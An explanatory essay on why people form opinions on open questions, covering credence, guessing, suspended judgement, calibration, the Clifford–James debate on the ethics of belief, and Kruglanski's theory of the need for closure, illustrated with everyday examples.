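# The pressure to hold an opinion on open questions, and how curiosity leads to early hypotheses

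## Opinions, degrees of confidence and not knowing

People often answer questions that they have no good grounds to settle. They name the cause of a noise, the motives of a stranger or the winner of next year's election when "I don't know" would be more accurate. Psychologists study the motives and mental habits behind this. Survey researchers find respondents giving views on matters they know nothing about, and epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and belief, ask when a person ought to hold a view at all. Work in all these fields depends on distinguishing between states of mind that people lump together in everyday speech when they say "I think" or "I don't know".

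Ruth, lying in bed at night, hears a knocking above the ceiling. It might be a heating pipe cooling, the wind moving a loose tile, or an animal. For Ruth this is an open question, meaning that the evidence available to her does not settle it. A plumber in the attic might settle it in a minute, so a question can be open for one person and closed for another.

### What Ruth might make of the noise

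If Ruth concludes that an animal made the noise, she has formed an opinion, which is a settled answer that a person holds or states as their view. If she holds it sincerely, it is also a belief. *Belief*, an encyclopedia entry by Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and adds that a belief typically works as a fixed point in later reasoning. Ruth, for example, now wonders how the animal got in instead of whether there is one.

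She might instead spread her confidence over the possibilities. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Ruth might give 0.45 to an animal, 0.3 to a pipe, 0.2 to the wind and 0.05 to something she has not thought of. The numbers add up to 1 because she assumes that exactly one of these made the noise. Philosophers often use bets to explain what these numbers mean. *Belief* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a restaurant. Someone who thinks it is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it is open and nothing if it is closed, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. Ruth should likewise pay at most 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if an animal made the noise and nothing otherwise.

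A lottery example gives some reason to distinguish between the words "opinion" and "credence", though philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one. Someone with one ticket in a large, fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the result as open. The same person may flatly believe, with much less confidence, that their son is at school.

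A guess is an answer that a person picks as the best available, without claiming to know it or having a settled belief. If someone asks Ruth what the noise was, "an animal" is a sensible guess, even though by her own estimate it was more likely something else. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) uses a lottery to show that such guesses are reasonable. One entrant, A, holds 48 of the 100 tickets, and 52 other people hold one each. People asked who they think will win can say "A", even though A's chance is below one half, or they can say "I don't know". Holguín argues that "A" is an acceptable answer however low the odds are, even if A holds only 10 of 1,000 tickets, a 1% chance, and everyone else holds one.

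Holguín concludes from cases like these that to think something is just to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand, and he finds strong reasons to say the same of believing. If he is right, guesses and opinions differ less than the definitions suggest. They still seem to differ in what the person does afterwards. Ruth can guess "an animal" and go on wondering, whereas an opinion would have ended her wondering, at least for the night.

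A hypothesis is a possible answer that someone takes up to test. To test for an animal, Ruth could spread flour on the attic boards and look for tracks in the morning. Or she could start with the pipe, even though her credence in it is only 0.3, because switching off the heating for an hour is easier than climbing a ladder in the dark. People choose what to test based on how easy the test is as well as on their credences, so they can pursue a hypothesis without believing it.

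Ruth may also suspend judgement, which means thinking the question over, finding that nothing she has heard decides it, and staying neutral. *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude* (Friedman, 2024) describes this as the "maybe" or "I don't know" option alongside belief and disbelief, though philosophers disagree about what the attitude consists of. Suspending judgement does not seem to require giving every answer equal odds, so Ruth can keep her uneven credences and still have no settled answer.

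Her brother has no settled answer either, but the question has never occurred to him, so he is not suspending judgement. Friedman calls this the null state, and everyone is in it about a vast number of questions. Mandelbaum and Ballarini make the same distinction when they list the ways of not believing a claim: believing the opposite, suspending judgement, and having formed no attitude at all.

People who have never considered a claim may still have something like a view on it. Hardly anyone has considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet anyone who knows the character would immediately say he was not. Some researchers call this a tacit belief. Similarly, the sleeping brother could be said to believe that no grand piano fell through the roof last night. He has no such belief about the knocking. If Ruth woke him and asked about it, he would say "I don't know".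 Ruth might say the same after an hour of careful thought, and a listener could not tell from their answers which of them had weighed the evidence.

### Believing an answer, saying it and acting on it

"Having an opinion" can mean believing an answer, telling it to other people or acting on it. These usually go together. Many philosophers of mind are functionalists, who identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects, and they commonly list sincere assertion and action among the effects of belief. Someone who believes that it is raining will tend to say so, and to take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. But any of the three can occur without the others.

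Ruth may be fairly sure that an animal made the noise but tell a nervous guest that it was only the pipes. In his 1928 paper *Attitudes Can Be Measured*, the psychologist Thurstone separated what people say from what they think, using "opinion" only for the verbal expression and "attitude" for everything a person thinks and feels about a topic. He pointed out that a speaker may be lying, or may soften a view out of courtesy. He thought that actions could mislead too, since a politician can show friendship and hospitality to someone he privately dislikes. Thurstone therefore treated both words and deeds as imperfect measures of an attitude, much as a thermometer is an imperfect measure of a room's temperature.

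Silence can mislead as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but says nothing. The opposite, a firm statement with little behind it, is probably more common in ordinary life. According to an essay on the website Edge, people in everyday conversation often assert things without evidence or cite statistics that are only guesses.

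People can also have good reasons to act on a possibility they don't believe. Suppose that setting a trap in the attic costs Ruth $10, counting her trouble, that an animal left alone would do $500 of damage to the wiring, and that the trap is sure to catch it in time. Setting the trap is then worthwhile whenever her credence that there is an animal is above 10/500, or 0.02. She can set it while believing that there is probably no animal up there, so a neighbour who sees the trap can't conclude from it that she believes there is one.

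Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, which means taking a claim as a basis for action in a particular situation, whether or not one believes it. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context and not in another, and that people may reasonably accept some things they do not believe and not accept some things they do. For example, Ruth may sincerely believe that the ladder to the attic is stable but still shake it before she climbs, because a fall would be so serious that she will not rely on her belief without checking it.

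People sometimes have to act before they have enough evidence, which may help explain why they hold opinions they cannot support. Ruth must decide tonight whether to set the trap, but she can do so without settling what made the noise or telling anyone that she has.

### Calibration

Credences are useful only if they can be checked, and a single case is rarely enough to check one. Ruth gave 0.45 to an animal, and finding squirrel tracks in the flour did not make that number right or wrong. Many such judgements can be checked together, usually for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose someone holds ten claims at 70% confidence. If seven prove true, their confidence has matched their accuracy. If only five do, they look overconfident, and if nine do, they look underconfident.

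But ten claims are a small sample. If someone's 70% claims come true 70% of the time in the long run, each independently of the others, exactly seven out of ten will come true only about 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15% of the time. This is why *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) defines calibration over the long run, across all the answers to which a person gives the same probability.

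Several groups answered 500 two-choice questions, such as whether Las Vegas or Miami had more inhabitants. Participants chose an answer and then gave the probability that it was right, from 0.5 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. The 12 people without training in the task gave an average probability of 0.74 and were right 68% of the time. They claimed certainty for 22% of their answers, and 15% of those answers were wrong. On the easier questions, however, they knew a little more than they thought, since the answers they marked as pure guesses were right 60% of the time.

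A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.5 to every answer on a set of two-way questions, and gets half of them right, is perfectly calibrated but gives the listener no information. Calibration rules out confidence that the person's record does not support. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, accordingly describe the capacity to suspend judgement as a precondition for calibrated reasoning.

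### Why "I don't know" is a puzzle

People often lack the evidence to answer a question, and in many settings there is no penalty for saying "I don't know", yet they avoid saying it. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants six difficult questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline any question. The experiments tested the effect of AI advice, but each included participants who received none. When nothing was at stake, these participants declined only 17% to 44% of the time, depending on the experiment. The lowest figure comes from an experiment that also asked for a confidence rating after every response, which the researchers suspect may have encouraged guessing.

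These figures alone do not show that anyone was being unreasonable, because a guess can only help when errors carry no penalty, and a guess is not yet an opinion. Guessing is harder to justify in the version with money. In one experiment, some participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid on average only when the chance of being right was above one half. Those without AI advice declined just 21% of the time, and their rate of correct answers was 33%, so on average they would have done better to decline every question.

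Corpus research has found "I don't know" to be the most frequent three-word phrase in both British and American speech, according to Linguistics Research Digest's *I don't know* (2013). But the linguist Lynn Grant, who analysed British and New Zealand conversations, found that speakers use it more often to convey a feeling or signal how sure they are than to report that they lack the information. *Pragmatic uses of I don't know, boosters, and hedges* (2025) likewise found that the phrase has a variety of functions in conversation. Counting it is therefore a poor way to measure how readily people admit ignorance. Plain admissions of ignorance seem to be scarce in public. The Irish Times' *The lost art of admitting what you don't know* (2025) describes them as rare in television interviews and notes that many media training courses teach a technique for avoiding them.

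Several explanations are possible, and they may well work together. People may want an answer for its own sake, and psychologists use the term need for closure for the wish for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. The cause may also lie in how beliefs form. On what Mandelbaum and Ballarini call the Spinozan theory, people believe a claim as soon as they encounter it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort, while on the Cartesian theory they can accept it, reject it or suspend judgement from the start. Other people may reward a confident answer and think less of someone who has none. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) characterises curiosity as a desire for knowledge, and this desire may lead a person like Ruth to look for possible answers and then settle on an early one.

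## Suspended judgement: what it is and when it is called for

Ruth has been awake for an hour and has no settled answer about the noise above her ceiling. Her sleeping brother has no answer either, but only Ruth has suspended judgement. Philosophers disagree about what makes the difference. It may be a particular credence, a belief about her own state of mind, a lasting interest in the question, or just that she tried to answer it and failed. The disagreement affects when people ought to suspend judgement, since someone can have good reason not to believe an answer without having any reason to keep the question in mind.

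### Having no belief either way

On the simplest account, suspending judgement on a question is just not believing any answer to it. This is too broad, since it counts Ruth's brother as suspending judgement. McGrath, in *Is Suspension of Judgment a Question-Directed Attitude?*, points out that it even counts coffee cups. Limiting the account to those who can understand the question would exclude the cups but not the brother.

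A better version adds that the person must have considered the question. Friedman challenged this version with the case of a man who starts thinking about a question and drops it minutes later when a plumber arrives. He has considered the question and believes no answer, yet he does not seem to have suspended judgement. Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, replies that the man stopped before he had finished considering the question. In Guilielmo's repaired account, people suspend judgement when they have examined a question, however briefly, and the examination has left them unable to judge.

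Describing suspension as being "unable to judge" suits quick, ordinary cases. A pedestrian who cannot tell whether an approaching car will stop does not seem to adopt any further attitude or commit to anything. *Suspension and Scepticism* (2026) also challenges the assumption that suspending requires a distinctive mental state. But "unable to judge" seems a poor description of people who hold back from a judgement they could easily make. A juror who hears one damning witness and decides to wait for the other three is able to conclude that the defendant is guilty.

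### Whether a credence of 0.5 is suspended judgement

In *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, del Rio (2022) argues that someone can suspend judgement on a claim without having a credence of exactly 0.5 in it. The two are easy to equate because someone with a credence of 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads seems neutral. But if 5,001 of a lottery's 10,001 tickets win, a ticket holder's credence in winning should be slightly above 0.5, and it would be odd to say that the holder can no longer suspend judgement.

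The natural repair is to allow a range of middling credences. Lord (2019), in *Suspension of Judgment, Rationality's Competition, and the Reach of the Epistemic*, tries a range from 0.33 to 0.66 and, drawing on an argument of Friedman's, considers a person who has no evidence about any of three unrelated claims. The person may surely suspend judgement on each claim. It seems that they may also suspend judgement on whether all three are true, since they have no evidence about that either. But even with a credence of 0.66 in each claim, their credence in all three together should be 0.66 × 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.29, which is below the range. Similarly, even with a credence of only 0.33 in each, their credence that at least one is true should be about 0.70, which is above the range.

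A wider range has the same problem, though it takes more claims to produce it. With a range from 0.01 to 0.99, seven unrelated claims at even odds are enough, because the chance that all seven are true is 1 in 128, which is below the range. del Rio concludes that the range would have to include everything between 0 and 1. Assuming that nobody suspends judgement and believes by means of the same credence, belief would then require complete certainty. That is hard to accept, because del Rio, for example, believes that the time is 5:26 p.m. but isn't willing to bet his life on it.

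The argument is weaker than it looks, though. If asked whether seven fair coins will all land heads, most people would probably say "no" rather than "I don't know". Lord defends the step from the separate claims to their combination only for small sets. Someone could therefore settle on a range such as 0.05 to 0.95, which his three claims don't rule out if the person gives each even odds.

Other cases count against equating suspended judgement with any range of credences. McGrath imagines a person who has a credence of 0.4, lodged in memory for no good reason, that a neighbour's middle name is Alfred. This person doesn't care about the matter and isn't thinking about it, so it would be strange to call this suspended judgement. A person can also suspend judgement without having any credence. McGrath's *Being Neutral* describes a student who opens a neuroscience textbook on the first day of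 a course and reads a question about which neurotransmitters play a part in some forms of depression. The student might feel silly putting a number on any answer, and some philosophers think he would be right not to. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* quotes James Joyce's view that the proper response to incomplete evidence is to refrain from assigning precise probabilities. A credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads, by contrast, rests on good evidence about how coins behave. So a credence of 0.5 often goes with suspended judgement, but the two seem to be different.

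### Beliefs about one's own neutrality

Perhaps Ruth differs from her brother in knowing that she has no answer. Several philosophers have treated suspended judgement as this kind of belief about oneself. In one version, a person suspends judgement on a claim by believing that they don't know whether it is true. Friedman's counterexample is someone who believes that Tenzing Norgay reached the summit of Everest but thinks the evidence isn't quite enough for knowledge. This person believes that they don't know whether he did, yet they aren't neutral on the question.

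The philosopher Sean Crawford's version avoids this by requiring people to believe that they have no belief either way, and to be right about that. Masny (2018), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, thinks these two conditions are not enough. Ada is at an airport five minutes before her flight is due to leave, and she correctly thinks that she has no belief about whether it will be delayed. She then hears an announcement that the plane needs an hour of repairs, but she forms no belief and goes on saying that she suspends judgement. Something has clearly gone wrong, but Crawford's conditions don't explain what, because an accurate belief about her own mind does not commit her to responding to the announcement. Masny therefore adds a third condition, that the person intends to judge one way or the other.

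On these accounts, suspending judgement is more sophisticated than believing because it requires thoughts about one's own beliefs. Lord finds this implausible because he thinks young children and animals suspend judgement too. Masny answers that they may be able to represent beliefs, and cites experiments in which 15-month-olds looked longer when someone searched for an object where that person should not have expected it. But those experiments concern other people's beliefs, and Masny concedes that it is hard to study directly whether young children and animals can represent their own.

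### An attitude to a question

Friedman argues that suspended judgement is an attitude to a question, whereas belief is an attitude to a claim. Part of her case is that English speakers say "Sam believes that grass is green" but not "Sam suspends judgement that grass is green". Instead, they say that Sam suspends judgement about *whether* grass is green or about *who* is coming to the party, and phrases of this form normally stand for questions. She accepts that this is not decisive, since someone could reply that suspending judgement on whether mushrooms grow on trees is an attitude to two claims, that they do and that they don't.

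Her argument from conceptual limits is meant to block this reply. The possible answers to "What is the earth's core made of?" are all the claims of the form "The earth's core is made of x", where x might be nickel, sulphur or corduroy. Nobody could list them all. Someone who lacks the concept of sulphur cannot grasp the claim that the core is made of sulphur, and people cannot have attitudes to claims they cannot grasp. Yet this person understands the question and can suspend judgement on it. So suspending judgement on a question cannot consist in having an attitude to each of its possible answers.

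McGrath agrees that people suspend judgement on questions but thinks that little follows from it. Being opinionated about who the greatest president was is also a relation to a question, but it amounts to no more than believing one of the answers. They disagree about Friedman's further claim that suspending judgement, like curiosity, involves a pull towards an answer. Friedman points out that it is incoherent to suspend judgement on a question while knowing the answer, just as it is strange to ask or wonder about something one already knows. In *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), she makes the stronger claim that people suspend judgement on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. By inquiring she means having the question on one's agenda and being sensitive to information that bears on it, which need not involve doing anything.

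If Friedman is right, suspended judgement comes early. Ruth hears the knocking, searches her memory for an explanation, finds none and adds the question to a mental list of things to find out. At that moment she starts to wonder and suspends judgement, well before she runs out of ideas.

### Waiting, giving up and staying undecided

McGrath objects that people can suspend judgement while giving up inquiry for now. Someone may find the evidence so complicated that more thought doesn't help, and plan to return to the question next year, when there might be better evidence. Friedman replies that this person can stay interested in the question without working on it, much as people can be curious about something all their lives and never look into it.

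In McGrath's harder version of the case, an important judgement, perhaps about whether someone should lose their job, depends on a report due next week. The person judging worries about jumping to a conclusion, and so manages to stop being curious until the report arrives. McGrath thinks this person is still suspending judgement. Friedman thinks anyone with no interest left is back in the null state, like Ruth's brother. She asks why someone would bother to keep a question in mind without caring at all about the answer. Her reply is consistent, but it makes her theory hard to test, because she can reclassify any neutral person with no interest in the answer as being in the null state. She admits that intuition does not settle the matter.

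McGrath proposes that suspending judgement means putting it off. In November 2016 a Twitter user posted a photograph of buses in Austin and wrote that protesters against Donald Trump had arrived in them. Many people concluded that someone had paid the protesters. The buses were there for an unrelated conference, which a little checking would have revealed. Anyone who thought "hang on a moment" would have been suspending judgement in McGrath's sense.

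Suspending judgement doesn't have to take long. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? Most people are drawn to answer "100 minutes". Those who pause to work it out find that each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in five minutes.

This proposal explains some reasons for suspending judgement that don't depend on the strength of the present evidence. A patient with suspicious spots on the skin may have fairly good grounds for thinking them harmless, because earlier spots were harmless, but may still do better to wait a few days for a definitive test result. An employee comparing two insurance plans at midnight may do better to wait until morning. McGrath uses a separate term, agnosticism, for being too unsure to believe either answer. An American with no interest in football may be agnostic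 about whether Chelsea or Manchester United has the better goalkeeper without putting off any judgement. *Suspension in Inquiry* argues that these distinctions do not cover every case in which neutrality is warranted, because an attitude formed midway through deliberation needs a different justification from one formed as its conclusion.

Wagner's *Committing to Indecision* (2024) offers a way to settle much of this dispute. She starts from plain indecision, in which a person has considered at least two possible answers and settled on none. For example, Uriah, an amateur astronomer, has read several theories about what happened before the Big Bang and finds none convincing, so he is merely undecided. In Wagner's view, people suspend judgement when they commit to their indecision, which they can do in different ways.

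A person can stay undecided after closing a question or while keeping it open. Agnes, a physicist, has studied the same question for decades and concludes that science will never answer it. She treats her indecision as the result of her inquiry and stops looking, although new evidence could change her mind. Jane, a juror, has heard one of four witnesses and leans towards a guilty verdict. She commits to staying undecided until she has heard the others, because she knows that an early verdict would bias how she hears them.

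Wagner also allows people to suspend a belief that they still hold. Luke, a lay judge, hears an incriminating tape that the police obtained illegally. He can't simply stop believing what he heard, but he can deliberate as if he were undecided about it. *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance* (Flamini, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a detective is convinced that a politician she hates committed a murder. She refuses to base any step of her investigation on his guilt or his innocence, and discovers that his wife did it. Her refusal to rely on either assumption is the neutral counterpart of acceptance.

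Wagner's account seems the most useful of these because it explains why the others conflict. Friedman's description fits Jane, who still wants an answer, much better than it fits Agnes. A drawback of Wagner's account is that "suspending judgement" no longer refers to a single state of mind.

### Four hard cases

The table shows how the accounts apply to four cases. In the lottery case, the ticket holder is assumed to regard the result as open and not to have concluded that the ticket will lose.

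| To suspend judgement is to have... | Question never considered | Fair coin, not yet tossed | Ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance | Question thought unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no belief either way | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends | Suspends |
| a credence from 0.33 to 0.66 | Suspends only if a stray credence falls in the range | Suspends | Does not suspend | Depends on the credence |
| a belief about one's own neutrality and an intention to judge | Does not suspend | Suspends if planning to judge later | Suspends if planning to judge later | Suspends only by intending something that seems impossible |
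| an attitude to a question, with a pull towards an answer | Does not suspend | Suspends if at all interested | Suspends if at all interested | Suspends if some interest remains |
| a commitment to one's indecision | Does not suspend | Suspends if committed to waiting | Suspends if committed to waiting | Suspends if committed to leaving it undecided |

The lottery is the hardest case for the credence account. The holder's credence that the ticket will lose is 0.9999, which is far from the middle. del Rio thinks that people may reasonably believe that a particular ticket in a million-ticket raffle will lose, and if so, nobody has to suspend judgement about it. But the credence account also implies that nobody with accurate credences *can* suspend judgement about it. That seems wrong for someone who keeps the ticket and waits for the draw.

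The coin example is a problem for accounts that require more than neutrality. A passer-by sees someone about to toss a coin, thinks for a second about how it will land and walks on. This person has no plan to judge, no commitment and hardly any interest. Guilielmo would say that the passer-by suspended judgement, while McGrath would call them agnostic. The choice of word may not matter much, since both philosophers agree that the passer-by considered the question and formed no belief.

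Unanswerable questions are the main problem for Masny. Lord's example is whether there was an even number of food particles in Karl Marx's beard when he died. Nobody will ever find out, so it makes no sense to intend to judge. Masny accepts that it is therefore inappropriate to suspend judgement on a question one believes is impossible to answer. Lord replies that being certain one will never have evidence is a standard reason for suspending judgement. He proposes two attitudes, one that disposes people to look for an answer and one that disposes them to bury the question and ignore it. Burying seems right for the question about Marx's beard, and Agnes's attitude to the Big Bang is close to it.

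### Balanced arguments and a life without opinions

Suspended judgement, in the broad sense of staying neutral on a question one is considering, is called for when the evidence does not sufficiently support any of the answers. Friedman points out that weak evidence only shows that a person should not *believe* an answer, and people can meet that requirement by forgetting the question. They need a further reason to keep it in mind, such as a wish to know or a decision that depends on it.

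Sextus Empiricus, a physician and philosopher who probably wrote around 200 CE, thought that this happens far more often than people suppose. He is the main source for Pyrrhonism, a school of scepticism named after Pyrrho of Elis. In *Outlines of Scepticism* he describes scepticism as an ability to set arguments and appearances against each other. A sceptic looks for an argument against a claim that is just as convincing as the claim itself, finds no reason to prefer either side, and suspends judgement. Sextus says that tranquillity then follows, as a shadow follows a body.

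A tower, for example, looks round from a distance and square from close by. A sceptic who meets an argument they cannot answer recalls that it was itself once unknown, and that there may be a good opposing argument that nobody has thought of yet. In a passage that Friedman quotes, Sextus distinguishes sceptics from those who think they have found the truth and from those who say that nobody can find it. The sceptics, he writes, "are still investigating".

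One weakness of the method is that a skilled debater can build a case for almost anything, so two speeches can be equally persuasive even when the evidence behind them is very unequal. The appeal to arguments that nobody has thought of applies to every claim, so it cannot help anyone tell an open question from a closed one. Sextus also writes mostly as if suspended judgement simply happens to people who find two sides equally convincing, and he gives less help with whether they should find them equally convincing.

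His critics, ancient and modern, objected that nobody could live without opinions, since a person who suspended judgement on whether bread nourishes or cliffs are dangerous would starve or fall. David Hume wrote in 1748 that all human life would perish if everyone consistently followed the sceptics' principles. Sextus had already answered that sceptics live by appearances. They eat when they are hungry, follow the laws and customs they grew up with, and practise the skills they have learned. They accept that honey appears sweet but suspend judgement on whether it is sweet by nature.

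Scholars disagree about whether this reply works. Myles Burnyeat argued in 1980 that it does not, because a sceptic to whom the arguments appear balanced seems to believe that they are balanced. Michael Frede read Sextus as allowing ordinary beliefs and suspending judgement only on theories about how things really are. On Frede's reading the objection fails, but the scepticism is also much milder. Either way, the objection applies only to people who suspend judgement about everything, not to someone who merely has no opinion on a stranger's motives.

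### Clifford's rule and James's reply

The mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the best-known argument that people have a duty not to believe without good evidence. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) begins with a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He has doubts about the ship but talks himself out of them, reflecting that she has come through many storms and that Providence will protect the families on board. She sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him responsible for the deaths although he sincerely believed that the ship was safe, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. He would have been just as guilty if she had arrived safely. The argument from there can be set out as follows:

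1. Every real belief influences action, if not now then later, and makes it easier to accept other beliefs like it.
2. People pass their beliefs on, so that a belief is never a purely private matter.
3. People who believe without good evidence weaken the habit of testing claims, in themselves and in those around them, and a society that loses this habit sinks back into savagery.
4. So believing on insufficient evidence wrongs other people, whether or not the belief turns out to be true.
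5. It is therefore wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

Clifford anticipates the complaint of a busy man who has no time to study the evidence, and replies that such a man "should have no time to believe."

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which seems too weak to support a rule without exceptions. An unfounded belief about which supermarket queue is moving faster might slightly erode the habit of testing beliefs, but hardly enough to wrong society. Clifford also does not say how much evidence is sufficient. The rule is much more convincing where the stakes are high and the person could easily check, as the shipowner could have done by having the ship inspected. It is also less paralysing than it sounds, because Clifford says that people often have a duty to act on probabilities when the evidence does not yet justify belief,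 partly because acting is how they get more evidence.

The psychologist and philosopher William James replied to him in *The Will to Believe* (1896). James calls a choice between two possible answers an option. An option is *live* if both answers have some appeal for the person choosing, *forced* if there is no way to avoid choosing, and *momentous* if the opportunity is unique or the stakes are high. A place on an expedition to the North Pole is momentous, but a chemist's decision to spend a year testing a theory is not, because all the chemist can lose is time. James calls an option with all three features genuine. His argument goes roughly like this:

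1. People have two aims in forming beliefs, to gain truth and to avoid error, and these can conflict.
2. Evidence cannot show which aim matters more. Those who always suspend judgement when in doubt are giving way to a feeling, the fear of being wrong.
3. The evidence cannot settle some genuine options.
4. When an option is forced, leaving the question open carries the same risk of losing the truth as answering "no".
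5. So in these cases suspending judgement is itself a choice made from feeling, and people have the right to let their feelings choose belief instead.

The first premise seems right, and Clifford neglects it. Someone who never believed anything would avoid all error but gain no truth. The fourth premise is the doubtful one. A person who suspends judgement on a religion and does not practise it may miss whatever benefits it offers, just as an atheist would. But the similarity is in their conduct. The undecided person is still open to new evidence, and might choose to practise the religion without yet believing it. James would answer that some benefits go only to believers, which may be true of religion.

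### Which everyday questions are forced

James gives "Either accept this truth or go without it" as an example of a forced option. Taken literally, this would make every question forced, since everybody either believes that a squirrel made Ruth's noise or does not. For his argument, a question is forced only if a person who stays neutral loses something that only a believer can have. By that test, most of the questions on which people offer opinions are not forced. Someone who has no view on why two celebrities separated or whether a distant war will end this year loses nothing. James makes the same point about the newly discovered X-rays. He says that it makes no difference to most people whether they have a theory about them, and that in such cases it is better to keep weighing the reasons on both sides.

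Other questions have a deadline. A traveller reaches a platform as the doors are closing and is not sure that the train is hers. She must board or stay, and hesitating has the same result as staying. Suppose boarding the wrong train would delay her by 30 minutes and missing the right one would delay her by 60. If her credence that the train is hers is 0.4, the expected delay is 24 minutes if she stays (0.4 × 60) and 18 if she boards (0.6 × 30). She should board, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong train. Like Ruth deciding about the trap, she has to act but does not have to form an opinion about whether the train is hers.

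The same is true of many decisions that seem to demand an opinion. A voter has to choose by election day and can do so on a best estimate. A surgeon may have to operate on a probable diagnosis. A criminal jury must return a verdict, but undecided jurors do not have to invent an opinion, because the burden of proof requires them to acquit. James himself says that the need to act is seldom so urgent that a false belief is better than none. He makes a partial exception for law courts, which have to decide on the best evidence available.

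James is most convincing about questions whose answer depends partly on the belief. Whether a new acquaintance likes someone may depend on that person's showing trust, and people who keep their distance until they have proof of being liked will probably never get it. Self-confidence can work similarly, as when a climber is more likely to make a difficult jump if sure of success. Even here, acting friendly on a hopeful guess may often be enough, though people can find it hard to keep up warmth or confidence they do not feel.

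That leaves a few questions on which people do have to form an opinion, about personal trust and their own abilities, and perhaps about religion if they could seriously believe either answer. Nobody has to form an opinion about Ruth's noise or the colour of the uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and people outside the campaigns don't have to form one about next year's election.

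## The need for closure: wanting any answer over none

Sextus thought that suspending judgement brings tranquillity, but psychologists who study uncertainty commonly assume that open questions are uncomfortable and that people often settle them to feel better. If that is true of Ruth, her wish to stop wondering may be the main reason she concludes that an animal made the noise, and blaming a pipe would have satisfied that wish equally well.

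### Doubt as an irritation

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave an early version of this idea in *The Fixation of Belief*, a magazine article from 1877. He describes doubt as an uneasy state that people struggle to escape, and belief as a calm one that they don't want to leave. He compares doubt to the irritation of a nerve, and inquiry, his word for the struggle to get from doubt to belief, to the reflex that follows. Since the struggle starts and stops with the doubt, Peirce concludes that its only aim is to settle opinion. In his view, a firm opinion satisfies people completely whether it is true or false, even though they may think they want a true one.

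That conclusion goes too far. A collector who unknowingly buys a forgery is satisfied with it, but she wanted a genuine painting. Similarly, people are content with a false belief only because they think it is true. Still, Peirce seems right that a false answer relieves doubt as well as a true one if the person believes it. The relief therefore gives people no reason to prefer the answer with better evidence.

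Peirce also noticed that people cling to the particular beliefs they have. A friend once begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce thought people often cling to their views because they dislike being undecided, and that this dislike can grow into a "vague dread of doubt". He doubted that they could keep it up, because they keep meeting others who disagree and eventually suspect that those opinions may be as good as their own.

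In the late 1940s the psychologist Else Frenkel-Brunswik proposed that some people find unclear situations much harder to bear than others do. She called this intolerance of ambiguity and defined it as a tendency to see things in black and white and to reach conclusions too early. In one of her tests, people saw a series of pictures in which a dog gradually turned into a cat. She counted those who kept calling it a dog the longest as the least tolerant of ambiguity. But this test measures how long people keep an answer, while her definition is mostly about how early they reach one. Someone could quickly say "dog" and then change to "cat" just as quickly.

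### Kruglanski and Webster's theory

In *Motivated closing of the mind* (1996), the social psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described the need for closure as a single motive that leads people both to reach an answer early and to keep it. Any definite answer satisfies this need. In *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness* (2004), Kruglanski gives the example of a college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's test score to make a decision. The officer doesn't mind whether the score is high or low, whereas the applicant's mother badly wants it to be high.

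If the first sign of the result is bad, the mother will probably keep looking for better news, whereas an officer with a strong need for closure should be inclined to stop at the first clear sign, good or bad. Kruglanski adds that nobody adopts an answer they think is false, so the need for closure has to work without people noticing it. Those who stop early and those who search for a long time may both feel that they have considered the right amount of evidence.

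The need for closure is partly a lasting trait and partly a passing state. It ranges from a strong wish for an answer to a strong wish to avoid one. In Kruglanski's view, it rises with anything that makes having an answer more attractive or lacking one worse. A deadline raises it because a person without an answer will miss the deadline. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom raise it by making further thought unpleasant, since an answer would let the person stop thinking. The need should also be higher among people whose parents admired firm opinions, and whenever somebody demands a judgement. So Ruth probably needs closure more at three in the morning, with work the next day, than she would on a free afternoon.

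People feel less need for closure when a mistake would have serious consequences, when they expect to have to justify their decision, or when they enjoy working on the question. They also feel less need for it when every answer is risky. Someone whose two friends have quarrelled may avoid deciding who was right, because either verdict could end a friendship. But fear of being wrong can increase the need for closure when the answer comes from a source the person trusts completely, such as a parent or a guru, because wanting the truth is then a reason to accept the answer at once.

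Kruglanski and Webster distinguish two tendencies that follow from the need for closure. Urgency is the inclination to reach an answer as soon as possible, which makes people seize on the first one they find. Permanence is the inclination to keep an answer for as long as possible, which makes people freeze on the one they have. People shift from seizing to freezing when the belief "crystallises", that is, when they start to treat a tentative idea as a fact.

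This implies that wanting an answer doesn't always make people closed-minded. Before Ruth has a view, a strong need for closure should make her easy to influence, and she might accept the first explanation a guest suggests. Once she has settled on an animal, the same need should make her resist a plumber who blames the pipes. By contrast, people who want to avoid closure have little reason to look for more evidence while the question is unsettled, but should welcome new information when the evidence starts to point to one answer.

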